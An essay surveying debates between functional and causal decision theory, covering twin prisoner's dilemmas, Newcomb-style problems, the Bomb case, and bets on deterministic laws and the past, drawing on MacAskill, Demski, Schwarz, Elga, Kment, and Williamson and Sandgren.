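One plausible condition is that the rule keeps holding when the inputs change. If a pack of cigarettes cost $5,000, an agent with the lesion would decide not to smoke, but she would still have the lesion. If we changed the payoffs shown to both copies, their moves would change together. Calculators likewise agree on every sum, not just on 6288 + 1048. This condition handles the clear cases, but it doesn't specify how wide a range of inputs two systems must agree on.

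Ordinary predictors would often fail such a test. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Such a predictor is good enough for a Newcomb problem, and most ways of predicting people don't involve running anything like their algorithm. He concludes that FDT would recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to adopt FDT.

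Demski is partly willing to accept this. He distinguishes cases where the agent's choice is only evidence about the prediction from cases where the prediction depends on the agent's function, and he isn't sure the agent should take one box in the first kind of case. He also thinks a national tendency might involve some shared reasoning. For example, perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it helps explain why this agent two-boxes. If she reasoned differently, those Scots might too, though they may be too few to change the prediction.

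In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek defends a version of the proposal that an agent should suppose she runs a different algorithm. He thinks it suits most human agents, who don't know which function they run. It agrees with functional decision theory about the lesion case, because an agent's algorithm doesn't explain a lesion she was born with. It also works for a predictor who has studied her, since the predictor would have found a different algorithm. But it has trouble with a distant twin, who would go on running the original algorithm.

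### A row of near-copies

MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a predictor and a statistical regularity. Suppose a lesion-like process causes some people to one-box and also causes money to appear in their opaque boxes. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If instead a go-between looks at the process, sees which people it will turn into one-boxers, and puts the money in their boxes herself, MacAskill expects functional decision theorists to recommend one-boxing. He asks why the go-between should matter so much. If we gradually made her less sophisticated, or gradually made the original process more like a predictor, at some point a tiny physical change would reverse the advice.

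Heighn, who defends FDT, replies in *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 5* that the go-between looks at the lesion, not the agent's brain. If so, she doesn't share the agent's computation, and the advice stays the same. This may be right about the go-between, but it doesn't help with the gradual series, which must begin with something that shares no computation with the agent and end with something that does.

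Demski answers that every theory has abrupt switches. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change can reverse their order. Likewise, if a coin determines the causal structure of a problem, a small change in the coin's bias can reverse CDT's ranking of the acts.

But in Demski's examples, the two acts are worth almost the same at the point where the advice switches. This need not be true when the advice depends on shared computation. Suppose the first in a row of programs is an exact copy of the player's, each later program differs from the one before it by one instruction, and the last computes something quite different. Suppose also that she is certain they will all match her move in this game. If each program either shares her computation or doesn't, then somewhere in the row a program that shares it is next to one that doesn't, and cooperating is $999,000 better against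 the former and $1,000 worse against the latter.

Uncertainty would smooth this out, as it did for a player unsure whether something guaranteed a match. If she weighs the two cases by her credence that a program shares her computation, the advantage of cooperating shrinks gradually along the row and reaches zero when that credence is 0.001, which is an ordinary switch of the kind Demski describes. However, she can be uncertain whether a program shares her computation only if there is a fact about it, and MacAskill used his calculators to argue that there isn't one. A defender could instead say that programs share computations by degrees, but would then have to explain how to measure the degree.

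### Outcomes the agent can see

In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only because the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent can see the bomb, and she will never meet anyone again.

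FDT recommends Left. If the agent's function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and there would be no bomb. Taking Right costs $100 almost every time, while a policy of taking Left burns the agent to death once in a trillion trillion times. Left is therefore better unless that death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks any decision theory should respect Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that someone who is certain what each act will lead to should choose the act with the best result.

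In the lesion case, a functional decision theorist gives a lot of weight to an outcome she is certain will not happen, while in the bomb case she gives almost none to an outcome she is certain will happen if she takes Left.

Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who calls a bet irrational after losing it, even though the odds were a trillion trillion to one in his favor. Demski thinks we should judge a policy by the probabilities that the problem specifies before the agent looks in the boxes.

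Some defenders of FDT express a similar idea by calling a situation impossible if it never, or hardly ever, happens under the policy the agent in fact follows. If her policy is to take Left, she practically never sees a bomb there. A story in which she sees one therefore describes an impossible situation, even though she can't tell this by looking. In the same sense, if she takes $10 when she could have had $5, taking the $5 was impossible.

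This helps explain why a functional decision theorist might disregard what is in front of her, but it doesn't help decide which outcomes to exclude. An algorithm has only one possible output, and in the same sense only one cell of the table is possible, but functional decision theorists still count at least one of the others. To evaluate a policy that she doesn't follow, the agent has to know what would be different if she did. Her twin would choose differently and the lesion would remain, but the definition gives no reason for treating the twin and the lesion differently.

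### Which theory does better?

Functional decision theorists might hope to avoid these questions by pointing to results. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would rather judge decision theories by how much utility they tend to achieve than by dominance.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) explains why a paper defending functional decision theory (FDT) did not persuade him when he refereed it for a philosophy journal. He calls FDT's advice in the twin case "insane", but admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

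Schwarz's objection to the argument from results is stronger. Like other two-boxers, he points out that among people who face the same situation, those who follow CDT do better. If we also take into account which situations people end up in, those who follow FDT often do better. He agrees that an engineer who wants to build a successful agent should consider this, but then she should also consider whether anyone is out to punish agents who use FDT.

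Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such punishments by considering only "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. With the perfectly reliable lesion, for example, every abstainer gets $1,000,000 and every smoker $1,000. Causal decision theorists will reply that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. Functional decision theorists can use their own notion of dependence to get the verdicts they want, but then they need the test for a shared computation before they can say who did better.

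Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because people who follow it get more of what they want. MacAskill replies that if she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT. His hope is reasonable, because her abstaining would be good news about her health. But functional decision theorists don't think such news is a reason to abstain, so they shouldn't rely on what a parent would be glad to hear.

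Schwarz also describes a case where a shared computation seems to make people worse off. A man is deciding whether to have children, and he knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. Someone in the same position who followed CDT would have none and be happier.

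A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that a perfect link between the generations would make the story inconsistent. The man's grandfather must have faced the choice too, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason to have children. The family would have died out with that ancestor. Schwarz answers that he meant the link to be imperfect, and that he can't see any statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here.

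He does think that people who cooperate with their twins may have an advantage, but he would explain it by what they care about. Suppose a player values her twin's money as much as her own. With the standard payoffs, the table then contains their joint earnings:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $2,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Defect** | $1,001,000 | $2,000 |

Cooperating is now better in both columns, so a causal decision theorist will recommend it. Schwarz suggests that evolution could have favored cooperation in this way without favoring a different decision theory. This may well explain why people cooperate, but it doesn't settle what a player should do if she cares only about her own money.

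MacAskill proposes keeping CDT and applying it to characters as well as acts. Defecting can then be the right act even if it is best to be the kind of person who cooperates. The argument has continued. *Functional Decision Theory Not Even Wrong Also Wrong* (2026) insists that decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are good to have, and *Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment* (2026) describes the two sides as at an impasse. Demski rejects MacAskill's separation of acts from character. He thinks the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, which should consist of the best acts.

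## A bet on the laws of nature

When causal decision theorists ask what would have happened if a copy had chosen differently, they hold her twin's move fixed. This needs some explaining if the world is deterministic, because the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at any one time then determine what happens at every other time. So if a copy cooperates, we have to change either the past or the laws to imagine her defecting instead.

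### Where the miracle happens

In 1979 Lewis proposed changing the laws, but only slightly. As Kment describes his account, we look for the possible worlds that best combine a past like ours with obedience to our laws. These worlds match ours until the moment of choice or shortly before it. Then a small "miracle", an event that our laws forbid, makes the agent act differently, and afterwards everything obeys our laws again. The miracle breaks no law of the world where it happens, because a regularity that has an exception in a world is not one of that world's laws.

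Suppose two copies both cooperate, and we ask what one of them would have received if she had defected. We imagine a small miracle in her machine, such as a transistor switching on when it should have stayed off. No signal can reach the other machine in time, and, as with Schwarz's duplicates, we have no reason to add a second miracle there. Her twin therefore still cooperates, and she gets $1,001,000.

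This is the best support for counting mismatched outcomes, because it explains why they matter even to a player who is certain they won't occur. The argument depends on when the miracle happens. If it happened before someone copied the program, both runs would inherit the change and both would defect. On Lewis's account it happens shortly before the choice, so it affects only one run.

### Denying what one believes

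Arif Ahmed's Betting on the Laws (2013) shows that these miracles can cause trouble. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe a scientist who is finishing a paper about whether a deterministic system of laws, \(L\), governs the universe. She is almost sure that it does. In her conclusion she must either affirm \(L\) or deny it, and she cares only about writing something true. If a true conclusion is worth 1 and a false one 0, her table seems to be this:

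| | \(L\) is true | \(L\) is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Affirm** | 1 | 0 |
| **Deny** | 0 | 1 |

With a credence of 0.99 in \(L\), affirming is worth 0.99 and denying 0.01. She should obviously affirm it.

Standard causal decision theory (CDT) doesn't give this result if we use Lewis's account to work out what each act would lead to:

- Suppose \(L\) is true and she is going to affirm it, so she will be right. If she had denied it, a miracle would have occurred. \(L\) would then have been false, and her denial would have been right too.
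- Suppose \(L\) is true and she is going to deny it, so she will be wrong. If she had affirmed it, a miracle would again have made \(L\) false, and she would still have been wrong.
- Suppose \(L\) is false. Then, leaving aside some unusual cases in which the two acts tie, denying \(L\) would be right and affirming it would be wrong.

| | \(L\) true, she will affirm | \(L\) true, she will deny | \(L\) false |
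|---|---|---|---|
| **Affirm** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Deny** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Denying \(L\) weakly dominates affirming it, because denying is never worse and sometimes better. Let \(x\) be her credence that she will affirm \(L\), and suppose it is independent of whether \(L\) is true. Affirming is worth \(0.99x\) and denying is worth \(0.99x + 0.01\). Denying is worth 0.01 more, which is her credence that \(L\) is false, whatever \(x\) is. In Williamson and Sandgren's reconstruction, Ahmed's argument concludes only that CDT permits her to deny \(L\). The table shows that, leaving aside the ties, CDT requires her to deny \(L\) if she has any doubt about it.

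Causal decision theorists agree that she can't change the laws of nature. But on Lewis's account, the laws would have been different if she had acted differently. A causal decision theorist needs to avoid this implication while keeping the reason for counting the mismatched outcomes.

### Elga's dilemma

Elga proved that no way of supposing that an agent acts differently can solve the problem if the theory must also recommend two-boxing in a particular version of Newcomb's problem.

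He lets the agent affirm a deterministic theory \(D\) by raising her hand and deny it by keeping her hand down. In a second problem she has the same beliefs and the same two acts, but different payoffs. Let \(H\) be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with \(D\), entails that she raises her hand. With the standard amounts, the payoffs are:

| | \(H\) true | \(H\) false |
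|---|---|---|
| **Raise hand** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Keep hand down** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent can't affect what happened in 1900, so by the usual causal reasoning she should keep her hand down and collect the extra $1,000. But if \(D\) is true, she raises her hand exactly when \(H\) is true. \(D\) therefore rules out the two cells where she raises her hand and \(H\) is false, or keeps it down and \(H\) is true, just as a guaranteed match between copies rules out the two cells where their choices differ.

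A theory of supposition tells the agent how probable each combination of \(D\) and \(H\) is on the supposition that she performs each act. Elga uses letters for the unknown probabilities and zeros for the combinations that are impossible:

| On the supposition that she | \(D\) and \(H\) | \(D\), not \(H\) | \(H\), not \(D\) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raises her hand** | \(a\) | 0 | \(b\) | \(c\) |
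| **Keeps it down** | 0 | \(e\) | \(d\) | \(f\) |

Affirming \(D\) is better in the first problem only if \(a\) is greater than \(d + f\). Keeping her hand down is better in the second, however small the bonus, only if \(a + b\) is no greater than \(d\). Since no probability is negative, the first condition implies that \(a\) is greater than \(d\) and the second implies that it is not, so no theory of supposition can meet both.

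The conflict comes from \(d\), the probability that, if she kept her hand down, \(D\) would be false and the state of the world in 1900 would still be one that, under \(D\), leads her to raise her hand. The worlds where this happens are Lewis's miracle worlds. The case for two-boxing requires giving them a lot of weight, but the agent can't do that and still affirm the laws.

Elga also shows that we can't avoid the conflict by making both \(D\) and \(H\) independent of the act. If supposing either act leaves the agent's credence in \(D\) unchanged, both \(a\) and \(e\) equal that credence. If it leaves her credence in \(H\) unchanged too, then \(d = a + b\), so \(d\) is at least as large as \(a\). But \(d\) and \(e\) can't add up to more than 1, so her credence in \(D\) can't exceed one half. In *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), Schwarz explains the difficulty without algebra. He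 thinks we should hold fixed both what a twin did yesterday and the laws, because we can't influence either. But if the laws are deterministic, we can't hold both the past and the laws fixed while varying the agent's choice.

Elga concludes that causal decision theorists must give up one of the two verdicts or stop evaluating acts by a single method of supposition. Most of these theorists' proposals change which possible worlds the agent considers. Few were designed with twins in mind, so we usually have to work out what they imply for copies ourselves.

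### Changing the past instead

Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. On their view, if the scientist had denied \(L\), then \(L\) would still have been true, but the world would have been slightly different all the way back. Dorr argues that this is less strange than it sounds, because the differences could be as small as the exact positions of some atoms.

This view gives the right answer about the laws, but Williamson and Sandgren object that the same problem arises when the bet is about the past. Suppose a scientist is sure of determinism and almost sure that the universe was once in a certain state, and she must affirm or deny that it was. If the past would have been different had she answered differently, then denying the claim she believes once again does no worse than affirming it.

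Goodman and Dorr's view still seems to allow a mismatch between copies. Slightly different positions of atoms long ago could have led to a faulty transistor in one machine but not the other. One copy would then defect while the other cooperated, without any miracle. The player is certain that neither machine is faulty, but on this view we can consider worlds that she is certain are not actual.

### Impossible worlds and the actual laws

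Williamson and Sandgren prefer to keep both the laws and the past. One of their two repairs, which builds on work by Daniel Nolan, uses impossible worlds. If \(L\) and the past determine that the scientist will affirm \(L\), then in the nearest world where she denies it, \(L\) is still true and the past is the same. Her denial is false there, so affirming \(L\) is better whenever she is more confident of it than of its negation.

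This approach needs limits, since some impossible worlds contain every contradiction. Williamson and Sandgren therefore propose that, other things being equal, each additional impossible fact or event makes a world more distant from ours. Their proposal rules out, for example, a world where the scientist both affirms and denies \(L\).

The same rule is a reason to count the outcome where the twins choose differently. If one copy defects against the laws, that is one impossible event, and if her twin also defects, that is a second. The nearest world where she defects should therefore be one where her twin still cooperates. A logical decision theorist could instead say that the only impossibility is the function returning "defect", and that both button presses follow from it. But Williamson and Sandgren give priority to matching our world's past and laws, so they have no reason to change anything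 in the other room.

Their other repair keeps Lewis's miracle worlds and reinterprets the bet. When scientists argue about the laws, they mean the laws of the actual world. If the scientist had denied \(L\), a miracle would have occurred and \(L\) would have been false in the resulting world. But it would still have been true that the actual world obeys \(L\), so if her bet is about the actual world, she would have lost it.

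An obvious objection is that we can stipulate that the bet concerns whatever world she ends up in. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this would not be a genuine decision. They require that each state would still hold whichever act she performed, and the states in the second table for the bet on the laws don't meet this requirement. The state in the first column, for instance, is that either act would be right. But if she had denied \(L\), it might no longer have been true that affirming it would be right.

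In the copies' game, the payoffs depend on what the twin does rather than on the laws of nature, so reinterpreting the bet doesn't affect this game. On Lewis's account, the twin's move would also be the same whichever act the player chose, so the states meet the requirement, and the outcomes in which the two players' moves differ still count.

### When the agent knows what the laws forbid

Williamson and Sandgren acknowledge that both repairs have a side effect. Suppose a physicist convinces the scientist that if \(L\) is true, it determines that she will not affirm it. She can then be sure that affirming \(L\) would be a mistake, because she will affirm it only if it is false. But repaired CDT still recommends affirming \(L\), because it counts the outcome in which \(L\) is true and she affirms it anyway.

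Ahmed's Betting on the Past raises the same problem. Let \(P\) be the proposition that yesterday's state of the world and the actual laws determine that the agent keeps her hand down. She is certain of determinism and faces these payoffs:

| | \(P\) true | \(P\) false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise hand** | $10 | −$1 |
| **Keep hand down** | $1 | −$10 |

Raising her hand is $9 better in both columns, and she can't influence \(P\), so CDT recommends raising it. But if she raises it, \(P\) is false and she loses $1, while if she keeps it down, \(P\) is true and she wins $1. *Causal Decision Theory is false* treats this kind of advice as a refutation, because CDT recommends a bet the agent is certain to lose over one she is certain to win. The advice closely resembles telling a copy to defect, since in both games one act dominates only because of outcomes the agent is certain won't occur.

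In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) developed Selective Causal Decision Theory to deal with such cases. Before calculating, the agent crosses out any act-state combination that she knows would violate the actual laws. When she evaluates an act, she ignores the states crossed out for that act and scales up her credences in the rest so that they add up to 1. In Betting on the Past, raising her hand is then worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1. If no outcome violates the laws, the theory agrees with CDT, so it still recommends two-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

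A copy should cooperate if she is right to cross out the mismatched outcomes. The laws of nature rule out a mismatch only in combination with other facts, such as that the two machines are sound and run the same program on the same input. A faulty chip could cause a mismatch without breaking any law. Sandgren and Williamson's informal reason for crossing out outcomes is that it is futile to aim for an outcome if facts outside one's influence guarantee that it won't occur. That reason covers mismatched outcomes when such facts hold, but their formal rule covers them only if the description of the state includes the condition of the machines.

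Sandgren and Williamson also leave open whether the agent must be certain that an outcome violates the laws, be very confident that it does, or know that it does. If she must be certain, a copy who sees even a one-in-a-billion chance that the two choose differently without violating the laws should still defect. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the selective theory can recommend two-boxing in every Newcomb problem, as Sandgren and Williamson hope it can. Exact copies are a case where it could plausibly fail to do so.

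Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce deny that deterministic cases involve real decisions. Joyce holds that if each state settles what an agent does, she is finding out what she will do, not deciding. If we apply this to copies, "my twin cooperates" settles the player's own move, so CDT would advise neither cooperating nor defecting. The dominance argument would then fail because there is nothing to decide, but this wouldn't show that cooperating is better.

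Sandgren and Williamson reply with an example in which an agent chooses among three acts and each possible state rules out only one. One act pays $100 in the state that rules it out and nothing otherwise. Each of the other two pays $10 in both states that allow it. The agent always has two acts open to her, so this should count as a decision. The first act is plainly a bad choice, but CDT recommends it if she is confident enough of the state that rules it out. This seems a good reason to think decision theorists need a rule about forbidden outcomes and can't just set such cases aside.

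### Facts the decision does not affect

Kment also thinks that the agent in Betting on the Past should keep her hand down, but he uses the same principle for bets on the past and bets on the laws. He evaluates an act by the possible worlds where the agent performs it and everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. The unaffected facts include the laws, the past and the twin's move, and if they rule an act out, there are no such worlds. The agent should therefore evaluate each act on the assumption that these facts leave it possible.

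Let \(\mathrm{Det}\) be the proposition that the unaffected facts determine which act she performs, and \(\Diamond a\) the proposition that they leave act \(a\) possible. Kment shows that the value of \(a\) is then an average of its evidential and causal values:

\[
P(\mathrm{Det} \mid \Diamond a)\,EU_{\text{EDT}}(a \mid \mathrm{Det}) + P(\neg\mathrm{Det} \mid \Diamond a)\,EU_{\text{CDT}}(a \mid \neg\mathrm{Det}).
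\]

An agent who is certain that the unaffected facts determine her act should follow evidential decision theory (EDT), and one who is certain that they don't should follow CDT.

It follows that exact copies should cooperate if they are certain that the past and the laws determine what they do. A mismatch then gets no weight. But Kment's advice depends on whether the player thinks her own act is determined, not on whether the players can differ. In Newcomb's problem, he recommends one-boxing to an agent who is certain that her act is determined, even if the predictor is only 99% reliable. By the same reasoning, such an agent should cooperate with a replica who has a 0.99 chance of matching her, though all four outcomes are possible. But someone who is certain of a match and also certain that nothing determines her choice should defect.

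A little doubt about indeterminism is enough to make cooperating rational. Suppose a player gives credence \(\delta\) to determinism, is certain of a match if it is true, and is equally likely to cooperate or defect in that case. For either act, the weight on the evidential value is

\[
w = \frac{\delta/2}{1-\delta/2}.
\]

Cooperating is $999,000 better on the evidential side and $1,000 worse on the causal side, so she should cooperate when \(w\) exceeds 0.001. This happens when \(\delta\) exceeds about one in 500. The corresponding threshold is almost the same in Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor. Kment presents his theory as a hybrid, but with these payoffs very few people would be confident enough of indeterminism to two-box.

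Kment also considers the worry that the values of acts change abruptly at the line he draws. Suppose an undecided agent is certain that the past and the laws fix the chances of her acts, but not the acts themselves. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, even if one act has a chance of 0.9999. If she becomes certain that the past and the laws fix the act itself, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that this is unsurprising, because what she should assume when she evaluates each act also changes abruptly. This explains the change in values, but someone who finds that change implausible may reasonably doubt his view of what she should assume.

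His principle usually tells the scientist to affirm \(L\), but not always. Suppose she has been told that one of three things is true:

| Hypothesis | Credence |
|---|---|
| \(L\) is true and determines, with the past, that she denies it | 0.6 |
| \(L\) is true and determines, with the past, that she affirms it | 0.1 |
| \(L\) is false, and nothing determines what she does | 0.3 |

Her credence in \(L\) is 0.7. But if she assumes that affirming is possible, she must set aside the first hypothesis, and her credence in \(L\) falls to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. If she assumes that denying is possible, her credence that \(L\) is false is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. Kment accepts that she should deny \(L\). This advice is more defensible than the original, since \(L\) would most likely prevent her from affirming it, but he doesn't simply restore the verdict that someone confident in \(L\) should affirm it.

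### Keeping causal decision theory as it is

Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, looks for the mistake in Elga's proof instead. She treats the laws as a predictor who has already forecast what the agent will do. In CDT, how likely an agent thinks she is to choose each option can change as she considers the payoffs, and her view of what the predictor has forecast changes with it. Because Elga's two problems have different payoffs, Fusco argues that the agent may have different credences by the time she chooses in each, whereas Elga's proof uses the same credences for both.

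If she is right, CDT can give both verdicts without a new rule for excluding outcomes. But changing credences won't give a copy a reason to cooperate. As with a replica, her credence that the twin cooperates may rise or fall while she deliberates, but outcomes in which the two choose differently still count, so defecting stays $1,000 ahead throughout.

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that knowing the consequences of one's choice in advance creates no new problems for CDT, and that some of the apparent problems belong to our theories of supposition, which concern what would have happened if one had chosen differently. He offers such a theory in a separate paper. According to Schwarz's *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, it is meant to ensure that if the agent had chosen differently, no law would have been violated and the universe would have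 begun in the same way. Gallow treats the different choice as an intervention, like setting the value of a variable in a causal graph. If we intervene on one copy's move, no causal path leads from it to the twin's, so outcomes in which their moves differ should count on this theory too. Schwarz is not convinced that the theory succeeds.

Causal decision theorists disagree about which cases are a problem for CDT. Kment, like Sandgren and Williamson, thinks that CDT goes wrong in Betting on the Past. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz has the opposite intuition, that raising one's hand looks better, so he sees a serious challenge only in the bet on the laws. *Counterfactual Decision Theory* defends evaluating acts by what would happen if one performed them, although under determinism the laws or the past would have been different if one had acted differently, and the act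 can't cause that difference.

Someone who thinks it is a mistake to take a bet she is sure to lose also has a reason to exclude the mismatched outcomes. To defend defecting, she would have to explain why outcomes that require a broken law should count in the twin's case but not in the bet. She could point out that a faulty chip would produce a mismatch without breaking a law of nature, but the player is as certain that the chips work as that the laws hold.

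Causal decision theorists therefore can't dismiss logical decision theory just because it requires reasoning about impossibilities. They also need a rule for which law-breaking or impossible worlds to consider, and they have not agreed on one. Under Lewis's rule or Williamson and Sandgren's, a copy should defect. Under Kment's rule, she should cooperate if she is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice, although neither copy can influence the other.
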